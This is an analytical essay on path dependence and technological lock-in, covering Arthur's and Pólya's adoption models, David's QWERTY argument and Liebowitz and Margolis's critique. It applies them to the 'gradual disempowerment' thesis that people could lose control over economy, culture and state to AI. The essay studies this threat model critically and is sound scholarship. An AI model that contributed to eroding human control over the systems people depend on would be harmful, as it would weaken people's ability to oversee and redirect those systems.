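# Path dependence, technological lock-in and the loss of human control over AI

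## What path dependence and lock-in are, and what they might explain about AI

In economics and economic history, an outcome is path-dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. If a society's choice of technology is path-dependent, today's prices, tastes and engineering are not enough to explain it. Such a process can end in lock-in, where no user gains by leaving a technology on their own, even if all of them might gain by leaving together. The economist Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the idea of path dependence widely known with an account of the typewriter keyboard, and W. Brian Arthur built mathematical models of it in the same decade.

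Both ideas have since entered arguments about artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear that people will lose control to AI slowly, through many small decisions to rely on it, without any revolt by machines. Critics object that these scenarios treat technology as a force that drives itself. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls them "essentially technologically deterministic" and says they neglect social mechanisms that could redirect a technology's course, including path dependence and lock-in. Adding lock-in to the scenarios might answer this objection. If lock-in is common and strong enough, choices that each made sense to the person choosing could leave a society stuck with a technology it would rather not have, even though the technology has no will of its own. Whether lock-in is that common and strong is far from certain, and the answer depends largely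 on what one means by the term.

### How a technology gets stuck

David defined a path-dependent sequence of economic changes as one in which remote events, some of them accidents, can have an important influence on the final outcome. Mathematicians call random processes of this kind non-ergodic, meaning that their long-run pattern of outcomes can depend on their early history. For example, a marble dropped on a ridge may end up in either valley, depending on which way it first rolls, whereas a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom.

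The economic historian Douglas Puffert considers one kind of persistence trivial. Old equipment often stays in use because its owner has already paid for it and can run it for less than a replacement would cost. This persistence ends when the equipment wears out. Economists are interested in persistence that outlasts the equipment. For example, none of the track or rolling stock of the first modern railways is still in service, but most of the world's railways still use the track width those railways used.

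David gave three conditions for this longer persistence: technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and quasi-irreversible investment. Wall sockets illustrate all three. Plugs and sockets are technically interrelated because they have to fit one another, so neither can change alone. A householder whose kettle breaks buys another with the old plug, and an electrician who replaces a cracked socket fits the old pattern, because the rest of the house still needs it. Kettles and sockets wear out at different times, so they are never all due for replacement at once. Economies of scale arise because manufacturers can supply a common pattern more cheaply and in more variety, which gives the next household a reason to choose it too. The investment is quasi-irreversible because the owner cannot recover the money spent on wiring and appliances. Skills count as investments too, and in David's own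 case the typists' training mattered more than the machines.

Puffert explains why the three conditions work best in combination. Investment that people cannot easily undo creates switching costs, which are what a user must pay, lose or relearn to change. Interrelatedness and scale then make gradual change impractical and rapid change expensive, since many people would have to switch at about the same time. If one condition weakens, so does the lock-in. For example, a cheap adapter lets a plug of one pattern work in a socket of another, which reduces the need for the parts to match.

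Economists say a technology has increasing returns to adoption when it becomes more attractive to the next user as more people use it. When this happens because people benefit from using the same thing as others, as with telephones, economists call it a network effect. Increasing returns can also arise without that benefit, for instance when manufacturers learn to make a product better or more cheaply as they make more of it.

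Users can be locked in to an old system even when they would all be better off switching together. Suppose each user gets a benefit worth 10 while everybody uses the old system. A new system would give each of them 14 if everybody used it but only 3 to a lone user, and switching costs 2. Anyone who switched alone would end up with 1, so nobody switches, even though each would have 12 if they all did. The statistician Cosma Shalizi describes this situation in terms of game theory in *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995). Staying put is a Nash equilibrium, because no one can do better by changing only their own choice, but it is not Pareto-efficient, because another arrangement would leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

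People can be locked in to the best option available to them. If the 14 is lowered to 11, a lone switcher still ends up with 1, so the users are locked in just as firmly as before. But a joint move would now leave each of them with 9, so they are right to stay.

### Determinism, and the ground between it and free choice

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about the future of AI are best understood as philosophical disagreements about how technological change works, more than disagreements about material facts. The oldest position in dispute is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes.

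In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) reduced the strong version of technological determinism to two hypotheses: that the technical base of a society is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that changes in technology are the single most important source of social change. Few thinkers have fully defended both. One objection is that climate, religion, markets and politics shape both a society and its technology, so nobody can show that technology is the chief cause. The other is that people choose which devices to adopt, and determinism leaves little room for that choice.

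Winner's own subject was the related thesis that technology has somehow escaped human control. He labelled every version of it "autonomous technology", a phrase he traced most directly to the French writer Jacques Ellul. Unlike determinism, which is mainly about technology's effects on society, this thesis is about who steers technology. Winner took it seriously but did not fully accept it. He called it "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and then asked what people had observed that led so many to believe it.

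Technological determinism still has adherents. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, published a blog post titled "The future of AI is already written". In a reply, *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago argues that people can choose to advance some technologies ahead of others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They describe AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and reject determinism, especially the notion of AI as an agent that determines its own future. Rejecting these ideas does not rule out lock-in, which does not require AI to be such an agent.

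Jedlička takes his definition of determinism from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who in 2015 classified claims of this kind according to how far technology is said to follow its own course and how strongly it is said to shape society. In the strong form, technology has an internal logic and society adapts to it. In a weaker form, society also shapes technology, but technical momentum matters most. Social constructivists, at the opposite end, stress how groups with their own interests decide what a technology becomes. Jedlička leans towards constructivism, and borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people may decline to walk through. Dafoe thought that determinists and constructivists can each be right under particular conditions, so choosing between them is partly a matter of evidence.

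Winner described two positions in the middle of this range that come close to lock-in. In what he called technological drift, people adopt many innovations for narrow reasons, and the innovations interact to produce effects that nobody chose. The technological imperative is what a technology requires of its surroundings once people have adopted it. For example, a society that depends on cars must supply fuel, repair shops and roads. Winner added that this "has nothing to do with any occult force". Winner, a political theorist, was describing much the same thing that David called technical interrelatedness eight years later.

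His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to the Sevettijärvi area for fishing trips. Herders soon saw that snowmobiles would let them finish the annual roundup in a single operation, and they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact. The reindeer went wild. The herds also shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females, and many families could not afford to buy and run the machines and left herding altogether. A highly egalitarian community very quickly became unequal. The Skolts had deliberately chosen the snowmobile but not these consequences, and a family that regretted its purchase could hardly go back to skis and sleds by itself, because only organised groups on snowmobiles could now corral the animals.

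Lock-in belongs in this middle ground. Several outcomes are possible at the start, and choices or accidents settle which one comes about. What other people have already bought, built and learned then constrains later users. A strict determinist has to deny that more than one outcome was possible, so any case of path dependence is evidence against strong determinism.

Defenders of path dependence can still sound like determinists who put the past in charge instead of technology. David wrote that people who buy and make keyboards are "perfectly free to choose" and yet "held fast in the grip of events long forgotten", and he quoted Tolstoy on the bondage of great men to history. Readers who object to technological determinism may object to this too. But the definition of lock-in is more modest than David's prose. It means that no one gains by leaving on their own, and it does not cover agreements,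 laws or joint action. How hard these are to bring about has to be determined case by case.

### Four claims to keep apart

The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment depends on a mechanism of this kind more than any other argument about AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests partly because they depend on human labour and thought, and that people will lose influence over all three as AI replaces that labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one domain to deepen losses in the others until the process is effectively irreversible, even if no AI system makes a coordinated bid for power.

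Between the observation that a technology has stuck and a conclusion of that size lie four separate claims:

1. Persistence: people go on using a technology after the reasons for first adopting it have gone.
2. Inferiority: the technology is worse than an available alternative.
3. Irreversibility: people cannot undo the adoption.
4. Loss of control: people can no longer direct the systems they depend on.

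The persistence of a technology is the easiest thing to establish, and it implies little by itself. In the basic version of Arthur's model, one of two technologies takes the whole market, although neither is better for everyone. A country's wall sockets may follow a century-old design without giving anyone reason to complain.

Showing that an outcome is inferior requires a feasible alternative and a full count of the costs. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of path dependence, care only about remediable inefficiency, meaning a worse outcome that could be corrected for less than the correction would gain. In the calculation above, a joint move raised each user from 10 to 12. If organising that move cost each user a further 3, the cost would exceed the gain, and they would say that nothing had gone wrong. Puffert, who is more sympathetic to David, replies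 that in the cases that matter people usually could not foresee which option would turn out better, so an outcome can be worse even if nobody could have remedied it. He adds that path dependence also determines who wins and who loses, which a test of overall efficiency leaves out.

Irreversibility comes in degrees, as David acknowledges with the word "quasi". A household cannot change a national socket standard at any reasonable price, but a government could if it gave everyone thirty years to comply. Evidence that individual users do not abandon a technology is therefore weak evidence that a society could not abandon it, which is the stronger claim that Kulveit and colleagues need.

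Loss of control, unlike lock-in, is a claim about power. People who own kettles are locked in to a type of electrical socket, but they don't feel governed by it. According to the essay *Reframing Technocracy*, Winner thought the important question was "What governs?" rather than "Who governs?" He wanted to know whether the requirements of advanced technology prevail regardless of who holds office. Winner also reported an objection from Seymour Melman, a critic of the American military economy, who wrote that "Men may be captives, but only of other men." If a company owns a technology and profits from its customers' dependence on it, the customers may have lost control to the company. That would be a serious concentration of human power, but Kulveit and colleagues are also concerned that people could lose power without any other human gaining it.

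Different kinds of evidence on lock-in support different claims. A mathematical model can show that, under its assumptions, a technology could persist, even if it is inferior. A historical case can show that a technology did persist and, if someone measured the alternative properly, that it was worse, though David warned that his one story could not establish "how much of the world works this way". Laboratory experiments can test whether people stay with a worse option when a better one is available, and statistics on many technologies can show how often they do. The useful evidence on irreversibility is records of people and organisations that tried to give up a technology, including AI, and what they lost by doing so. Showing loss of control requires the most evidence, because there must be cases in which people wanted a different course on something important, acted together to get it,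 and failed because they depended on the technology.

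## Models in which increasing returns produce lock-in

Economists knew long before the 1980s that increasing returns can leave a market with more than one possible winner. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, recalled that the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had considered several firms whose costs all fell as they grew. Marshall could say only that the market would go to "whichever firm first gets a good start". Arthur went further by treating the start as a random process and following it one adoption at a time. The simplest such process is a game with coloured balls.

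### The Polya urn

An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. A player draws a ball without looking, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. A second red draw would raise the chance to 3/4, and a black draw after that would lower it to 3/5.

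Early draws change red's share far more than late ones. If the first ball added is red, the share rises from 50 to 67 per cent, while the thousandth ball changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles down. The mathematician George Pólya proved in 1931 that it settles at a random value, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1987, *Non-Linear Urn Processes*). It does not settle at all red or all black, even though each red ball makes further red balls more likely. The possible shares are already equally likely after two draws, when the urn holds three reds and one black, two of each, or one red and three blacks, each with probability 1/3.

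Positive feedback alone is not enough for one colour to take over. In Pólya's urn, the chance of adding a red ball equals red's current share, so on average that share does not change. For one colour to take over, the chance of adding a ball of the majority colour must be greater than that colour's current share.

The same three authors had made this precise in *A Generalized Urn Problem and Its Applications* (1983). Let x be red's share and f(x) the chance that the next ball is red. Suppose f(x) is less than x everywhere between 0 and some threshold, and greater than x everywhere between that threshold and 1. If f is also reasonably smooth near the threshold, then with probability 1 the share converges to either 0 or 1. Hill, Lane and Sudderth had proved convergence for two colours in 1980, and *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) credits three groups with discovering the generalised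 urn independently.

In the 1983 paper's example, managers who know little about two new technologies choose between them by asking some existing users which one they have and copying the majority, without comparing the technologies on their merits. If every manager asks one user, the result is Pólya's urn, and any division of the market can emerge. If every manager asks three, the chance of choosing the first technology is f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, where x is its current share of users. A technology with 60 per cent of users then attracts about 65 per cent of newcomers, and one with 80 per cent attracts about 90. A share above the threshold of one half tends to grow, and one technology's share eventually approaches 100 per cent.

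This result changes if a few adopters go against the majority. In *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics*, Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1994) let each newcomer follow the majority in a sample of earlier adopters with some fixed probability and the minority otherwise. With samples of three and one newcomer in ten going against the majority, by their formula the market settles at about 85 per cent for one technology and 15 per cent for the other. If more than one in six goes against the majority, the market ends up evenly split.

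### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

In the model that made Arthur famous, people respond to payoffs rather than copying one another as they do in the urn model. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) presents the model in its final form. In his commentary on the paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Scott Page counts over 13,000 citations to it.

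People arrive one at a time to replace equipment that has worn out. Each must choose technology A or technology B on the spot, and keeps it from then on. Half of them are of type R and have a natural preference for A. The other half, type S, prefer B. If a and b are the numbers of earlier adoptions of each technology, the payoffs, in the figures Puffert adapted from Arthur, are these:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
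|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.1a | 8 + 0.1b |
| Type S | 8 + 0.1a | 10 + 0.1b |

At first everyone follows their own taste. An S-type does better with A only when 8 + 0.1a is greater than 10 + 0.1b, so A must lead by more than 20 adoptions. Once it does, both types choose A and each choice adds to the lead, so no later S-type has a reason to choose B. The reverse happens if B leads by more than 20.

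Until that happens, the lead goes up by one whenever an R-type arrives and down by one whenever an S-type does. To an observer who does not know the order of arrival, the lead is a symmetric random walk, like the running score in a coin-tossing game. The walk stops being random when it reaches a lead of 21 for either A or B. These two leads are called absorbing barriers, and the walk is certain to reach one of them eventually.

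If the lead is now d, the next adoption changes it to d + 1 or d − 1 with equal probability. The average of (d + 1)² and (d − 1)² is d² + 1, so the square of the lead grows by one per adoption on average. Lock-in occurs when the lead reaches 21 (assuming that an adopter who finds the two payoffs equal follows their own taste). The square of the lead is then 441, so lock-in takes 441 adoptions on average. Half of all histories lock in within about 335 adoptions, but about one in twenty takes more than 1,150.

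If A leads by 21 after 441 adoptions, it has 231 users and B has 210. A has only 52 per cent of the users when B can no longer catch up, so someone looking only at market shares would think the two were still in close competition.

In the model, one technology is certain to end up taking all further adoptions, but chance determines which one. The first adopter raises A's chance of winning only from 50 per cent to at most 52, while a lead of 10 adoptions raises it to 74. Page distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions, and the model illustrates the difference, because the outcome develops as hundreds of adopters arrive and a technology that starts badly often recovers.

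Chance also matters much less if one type is even slightly more common. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix to a paper on simulation, gives the general formula. With 52 R-types for every 48 S-types, A wins in about 84 per cent of histories, and with 55 for every 45, in more than 98 per cent. So even when a market is certain to lock in, the winner can be predictable from people's tastes, and small events decide it only when the two types are closely balanced.

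Two further features of the model limit what it can support. Nobody in it switches technologies, so switching costs play no part and only newcomers' choices are locked in. Lock-in is also not obviously bad for adopters. After 100 adoptions of A, the next S-type gets 18 from A, which they would not have picked at the start. If those 100 adoptions had been split equally between A and B, that person would have chosen B and got 15.

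### Four properties of the outcome

Arthur identified four properties that a market can lose when returns are increasing. The first is predictability. An observer who knows all the payoffs and that the types are equally common can work out the odds, but cannot make a forecast of A's market share that converges on the true share as adoptions increase.

Non-ergodicity, the lasting influence of early events, is easiest to understand by first removing increasing returns from the model. Without the terms in a and b, R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B. The lead still fluctuates, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of adoptions. After a million adoptions, a typical lead is around a thousand, so the market is split almost exactly in half for practically every order of arrival. Diminishing returns keep the lead even smaller. Hydroelectric power, for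 example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so newcomers turn to whichever technology is behind and the lead shrinks. Early accidents therefore average out under constant or diminishing returns, but not under increasing returns.

Arthur called an outcome inflexible when a small tax or subsidy can no longer affect it. When A leads by 21 adoptions, an S-type gains only 0.1 by choosing A over B, so a subsidy to B slightly larger than that would make them choose B. After 100 more adoptions of A, the subsidy would have to exceed 10.1. Subsidizing B can therefore go from cheap to hopeless within a few years. Arthur also warned governments that want to keep two such technologies in use, such as road and rail freight, that the balance is unstable, because a small subsidy to the weaker one does nothing and a large one may drive out the stronger.

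The fourth property, possible inefficiency, needs a different set of payoffs, in which one technology is better for everybody.

### How every adopter can choose the worse technology

Arthur's second table has only one type of adopter. An adopter gets a return of 10 + 0.1n from technology A or 4 + 0.3n from technology B, where n is the number of earlier adoptions of the technology chosen. B starts with a lower return, but its return rises three times as much with each adoption.

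The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, and so chooses A. For the second, A's return has risen to 10.1 and B's is still 4, so the second also chooses A. Nobody adopts B, and after 100 people have adopted A, the next one chooses between 20 from A and 4 from B. The following table compares this history with one in which everybody chose B.

| Number of adopters | Payoff to the latest, all A | Payoff to the latest, all B | Total payoff, all A | Total payoff, all B |
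|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 31 | 13 | 13 | 356.5 | 263.5 |
| 61 | 16 | 22 | 793 | 793 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 33.7 | 1,495 | 1,885 |

The 31st adopter would do equally well in either history, and every later adopter would do better with B. These later gains don't make up for the early losses until the 61st adopter, when the totals are equal, and B's total is larger from the 62nd on. If only 50 people were ever going to need the technology, A would be the better choice.

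Chance plays no role in this example. All the adopters are alike, so the order in which they arrive makes no difference, and anyone who knows the payoffs can predict that A will win. Arthur called the outcome in such a case "trivially predictable". In the popular story about lock-in, an accident leaves a society stuck with an inferior technology. That story combines the unpredictability of the first table with the inefficiency of the second, and neither table has both. A model with mixed tastes and unequal rates of improvement can produce both, but unpredictability and inefficiency each need separate evidence.

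The second table also shows what the remedy would cost. To win over the first adopter, a subsidy must add 6 to B's payoff. The second adopter needs 5.7, because B has improved a little, the third 5.4, and so on. After 20 adoptions B's payoff reaches 10 without help and the subsidies can stop. They total just over 63, compared with a gain of 390 by the hundredth adopter. If the subsidies begin only after 100 people have chosen A, they must start at 16 and continue for 54 adopters, at a total cost of about 435. Arthur therefore advised governments with a clear favourite to act at the outset. He admitted that they seldom know which technology to favour, and that exploring many unknown paths is also expensive. He also suggested giving early adopters a limited right to compensation from later users, much like a patent. He doubted that this would work well, since latecomers could easily get round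 a narrow right and a broad one would discourage others from exploring.

Arthur thought cars might be a real case of lock-in. Petrol engines in North America seem to have pulled ahead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol and produced it in quantity. Arthur cited a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. The study compared a design on paper with an engine that had 70 years of development behind it. It makes a better steam car credible, but nobody knows how good steam cars would have become if they had been widely adopted. Petrol's success is still poor evidence that it was originally superior, since with increasing returns a technology may be better today because people adopted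 it.

### What the results depend on

The model's least realistic assumption is that returns never stop increasing. Each adoption adds 0.1 to the payoff, however many came before it, whereas most gains from learning eventually stop. Arthur noted that if returns level off, two technologies can share the market permanently.

Suppose, using the values in the first table, that each technology improves only for its first 100 adoptions, so that the bonus from earlier users can never exceed 10. Once both technologies have passed 80 adoptions, both bonuses lie between 8 and 10. The difference can no longer outweigh anyone's natural preference, which is worth 2, so from then on R-types choose A and S-types choose B. A lead of 21, which would cause lock-in, usually takes hundreds of adoptions to develop, so both technologies pass 80 first in about three histories out of four. Lock-in occurs in all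 but about one history in 200 if improvement continues for 1,000 adoptions, and never occurs if improvement stops after 20. Applying the model to a real technology therefore requires knowing how long the technology keeps improving with use and how strongly people's preferences differ to begin with.

Bassanini and Dosi (1998), in *Competing Technologies, International Diffusion and the Rate of Convergence*, complained that economists often misread Arthur on this point. They showed that unbounded increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for a monopoly. Arthur's second table shows why they are not necessary, since identical adopters would still all choose A if A and B both stopped improving after ten adoptions. They are not sufficient because, if a tenth of adopters could not use A at all, B would keep a tenth of the market however good A became. In a later version of the paper,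 *Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Rate of Convergence* (1999), they concluded that the outcome depends on how strong the increasing returns are relative to the differences among adopters. Arthur gave an example of such differences in cotton spinning. Two machines, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s because the ring worked well only with a narrow range of cotton grades and mills had access to different qualities of cotton.

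Models easily produce stable market sharing, but Bassanini and Dosi observed that it is rare in markets with network effects. Their explanation does not require unbounded returns. They proved that a market can approach monopoly faster than it approaches any lasting division. A division settles so slowly that conditions usually change first, so most of the stable markets people observe are monopolies.

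Arthur also kept expectations out of the model. His adopters know everything about the technologies as they stand, but their payoffs depend only on earlier adoptions, and they cannot wait for B to improve because their old equipment has already failed. Even a first adopter who knew the entire second table would prefer a payoff of 10 to one of 4, since all the benefit of starting with B goes to later adopters. Expectations do matter for standards such as a telephone system, where a user gains from everyone who joins afterwards. If people share a belief that either technology will win, that technology is a sensible choice from the start. Arthur expected such beliefs to be self-fulfilling even when there was little basis for them, and the 1989 paper concludes that rational expectations can make lock-in worse.

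Finally, nobody in the model owns A or B, so neither technology has a seller who can cut its price, advertise it or lend it to the first customers. Without such sellers, the arithmetic would be the same for steam engines and AI systems. Arthur confined his results to this case and left strategic behaviour as an open question. This is a large omission because the subsidy of 63 that would have rescued B is also an investment opportunity. Liebowitz and Margolis objected that an owner of B would pay the subsidy and recover the money from later adopters.

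## The argument that foresight and profit prevent inferior lock-in

The example of the owner who rescues technology B is one step in a longer argument. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argued that nobody had yet convincingly documented a market mistake that somebody could have corrected. They accepted that old choices have lasting effects, but objected that economists used "path dependence" for three different claims, and that good evidence for the weaker claims had made readers too ready to believe the strongest.

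### Three degrees of path dependence

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A man who once parted his hair on the left for no particular reason may do so for the rest of his life and lose nothing by it. A factory owner who picks a power system that will shape the plant for decades also loses nothing, provided she considered the long-term effects when she chose.

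In second-degree path dependence, a choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrated it with an invented history of home video. Buyers settle on the VHS format, and people discover only later how good the rival Beta format could have become. The buyers regret their choice and would find it costly to reverse. Liebowitz and Margolis denied that this outcome is inefficient "in any meaningful sense", because nobody could have chosen better with what was known then.

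In third-degree path dependence, or remediable inefficiency, people end up with a worse outcome although somebody knew, or could have found out, that a better one was feasible and worth its cost. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, gave the example of a country where most people would rather drive on the right. One early driver keeps left to avoid a puddle. The next drivers see this and keep left for safety, others follow, and everybody ends up driving on the left.

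The formal definitions compare the action people took with the alternatives available at the same date, valuing each by its total net benefits over time, discounted to the present. If no alternative was better, the action was path-efficient. If an alternative was better but nobody knew it, the action was efficient only *ex ante*, given what people could know beforehand, and the result is second-degree path dependence. Path dependence is third-degree if the action was inefficient even *ex ante*, because people could have known that an alternative was better.

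Liebowitz and Margolis counted only third-degree path dependence as a market failure, meaning that the market leaves people worse off than another feasible arrangement would. In the invented history of home video, a government with the same information as the buyers would also have chosen VHS, so the buyers' regret does not show that the market failed.

Liebowitz and Margolis took their standard of feasibility from the economist Oliver Williamson, who called it remediability. Under this standard, a critic of a market has to name an arrangement whose benefits exceed its costs, including the costs of organising and administering the change. Liebowitz and Margolis said that the world may fall short of this standard. The standard puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a failure.

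### What the adopters know

Liebowitz and Margolis applied these distinctions to Arthur's second table, in which everyone adopts A although B would have produced a higher total payoff from the 62nd adopter on. How to classify this outcome depends on who knows the payoffs. If nobody knows that B improves faster, choosing A is at most second-degree path dependence.

If everyone knows the payoffs, the outcome depends on how one reads the table. Suppose first that a user's payoff keeps rising as others join, as it does with telephones. Liebowitz and Margolis reasoned that anyone who expects more than thirty adopters can see that B will be better, so everyone chooses B and nobody has a reason to do otherwise. That could happen, but a shared belief that A will win would also be self-fulfilling, as Arthur had warned, because a lone buyer of B would get only 4.

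Arthur told Liebowitz and Margolis that he had intended the other reading of the table, in which a payoff depends only on earlier adoptions. They pointed out that later adopters then always do better, so anyone who can wait will wait, and neither technology gets started. Arthur had avoided this problem by assuming that people's old equipment has already failed.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that ownership can prevent lock-in to the inferior option. In their example, A and B are two sites where firms benefit from having other firms nearby. Someone who owns the land at an empty site can offer the first firms cheap leases, or even pay them to come, and recover the money through higher rents from later arrivals. The site with the larger eventual gains has the advantage because its owner can afford to offer more. A patent, a copyright or control of a critical component can put a technology's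 owner in the same position as the landowner.

### The subsidy as an investment

Suppose one company owns B, and A is free for anyone to use. As long as nobody has adopted A, it is worth 10 to every newcomer. The owner of B must therefore make up the difference when B is worth less than 10, and can charge the difference when B is worth more.

| Adopter of B | Payoff from B | Owner pays (−) or charges (+) | Owner's balance |
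|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | −6 | −6 |
| 11th | 7 | −3 | −49.5 |
| 21st | 10 | 0 | −63 |
| 31st | 13 | +3 | −46.5 |
| 41st | 16 | +6 | 0 |
| 100th | 33.7 | +23.7 | +885 |

The owner spends the same 63 as Arthur's government would, breaks even at the 41st adopter, and has made a profit of 885 by the hundredth. The owner's self-interest therefore brings about, without a government, the outcome that Arthur said each adopter's self-interest would prevent.

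An investor can rescue B even after 100 people have adopted A. The subsidies again come to about 435, and the owner recovers them by the 108th adopter of B. A company with enough money and enough future customers may therefore break a lock-in that no user would break alone.

If A also has an owner, that owner can offer subsidies. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that with 100 adopters A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 and B's up to 2,090, treating the payoffs as rising in steps of ten adopters. They counted one step too many for B. The correct limit is 1,750, which still allows B's owner to outbid A's.

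They concluded that inferior lock-in needs an unlikely combination of circumstances. Somebody must know that B is better while the adopters know little beyond their own immediate payoffs, and that person must fail to profit from the knowledge, even though they could buy the rights to B cheaply while everyone else underrates it. Companies do compete in roughly this way. In *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, Farrell and Klemperer describe firms using introductory offers and price wars to compete for customers over whom lock-in will later give them power, and find that this can adequately replace ordinary competition.

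The calculation works less well when only one technology has an owner. Katz and Shapiro, in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (1986), found that a sponsored technology may win against an unsponsored one even if it is inferior. In the table's example, with only 50 adopters, A would yield 622.5 in total and B 567.5, yet B's owner would still make 67.5 by subsidising it. The owner's profit motive would get the inferior technology adopted with any number of adopters from 42 to 60.

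The investment also makes much less sense for a product that spreads over generations than for one that spreads in months. If one adopter arrives each year, the owner pays subsidies for twenty years. An investor who wants a return of more than 5 per cent a year would never recover the outlay, however many adopters followed.

None of this contradicts Arthur, who excluded patentable techniques and trade secrets in a footnote to his 1983 paper. Liebowitz and Margolis showed how much his result depends on no one owning the technologies.

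### Replies about foresight and about who gains

No one will invest the 63 unless somebody knows the figures in the table. Arrow (1994), in *Foreword to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, praised Arthur for treating technology as a history in which people learn by using and doing. Puffert highlights Arrow's further point that the models apply where "expectations are based on limited information". Adopters and suppliers may all believe, wrongly, that A will stay ahead. No company then has a reason to subsidise B, and by the time B's merits are known, the market has settled on A.

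Liebowitz and Margolis can accept all of this and call it second-degree path dependence. They were also wary of claims about what an abandoned technology might have become. Nobody can prove or disprove that a century of investment would have made electric cars better than petrol ones, because nobody knows what engineers would have learned.

Some cases that involve ignorance are third-degree rather than second-degree. In a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan, each trial of a technology improves it and reveals more about how good it is. Whoever tries a neglected technology bears the cost, while later users share in the knowledge. A planner would count that shared knowledge as a benefit and might pay for more trials. Liebowitz and Margolis classed Cowan's case as third-degree because the failure could in principle be remedied. People could have learned more at a reasonable price, but nobody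 had enough reason to pay for the trials.

Puffert complains that the three degrees ignore who wins and who loses, and the subsidy example also shows how much this leaves out. If A is free and 100 people adopt it, they get 1,495 between them. If they adopt B instead and its owner charges the highest price the table allows, they get 10 each, or 1,000 in total, and the owner keeps 885. Total wealth is 390 higher with B, but the adopters are 495 worse off. Liebowitz and Margolis judged efficiency by the Hicks–Kaldor standard, under which a change is efficient if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. B is the right choice by that standard, but the adopters might still prefer A unless competition forced B's owner to charge them less.

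### David's case against the third degree

David rejected the classification itself. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997), he argued that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. A factory polluting a river is a market failure that may not depend on the order of past events, and an accident may decide which of several equally good standards a country adopts without causing a market failure. He had wanted economists to take history seriously and was surprised that critics treated his idea mainly as an attack on free markets.

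David's sharpest objection, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000), was that third-degree path dependence is incoherent. If everyone knew that a better arrangement was available, and the gain would cover the full cost of negotiating and carrying out a joint move and compensate anyone who lost, he argued, rational people would move. Such situations would therefore be "as scarce as hens' teeth". He and Arthur had used "lock-in" to mean a stable equilibrium, which people leave only when something from outside changes their circumstances. On this view, Liebowitz and Margolis had looked for a kind of lock-in that could hardly exist, so their failure to find it implied little about how common stable but inferior outcomes are.

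David also thought it wrong to ignore costs that people might have avoided at the start. In the earlier example, the 2 that each user pays to switch and the 3 for organising a joint move outweigh the gain from 10 to 14. Users face this total cost of 5 only because they started with the old system. If they had all begun with the new one, they would now have 14.

The year-2000 software fault threatened to make older programs malfunction when the date changed. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, put the likely cost of repairs at $300 billion, roughly what foreign companies had directly invested in emerging markets over the previous decade. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had called this a small sum for the world economy. David regarded part of such spending as the deferred cost of earlier decisions. The repair cost alone does not show that the original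 programmers chose badly, however, since storing years as two digits had saved scarce computer memory.

### Can anything fail the remediability test?

David accused the sceptics of arguing in a circle by claiming that markets cannot fail because markets would correct any failure. The accusation is fair against one use of the remediability standard, which assumes that people always act on worthwhile opportunities. Under the standard, a loss counts as efficient if removing it would cost more than it gained. If removing it would be worthwhile, people are assumed to have done so already. No lasting inefficiency is then possible, so there is no point in looking for examples.

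The legal scholar Mark Roe classified the same cases differently in 1996. As Liebowitz and Margolis summarise him, his strongest form of path dependence is a highly inefficient path that people cannot correct. People who fear a gradual loss of control to AI have something close to this in mind. Under the remediability standard, such a path is not a market failure, because people cannot correct it.

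If people don't always act on worthwhile opportunities, the standard is strict but a market can fail it. One reason is that private and public remedies may differ in cost. Williamson had distinguished between the two, and David complained that Liebowitz and Margolis left this out. If a government could organise the move in the example for 1 per user instead of 3, each user would end up with 11, and a market that left them with 10 would have failed. A remedy may also have existed only in the past. For example, a government that knew Arthur's table before anyone had adopted A would have had one.

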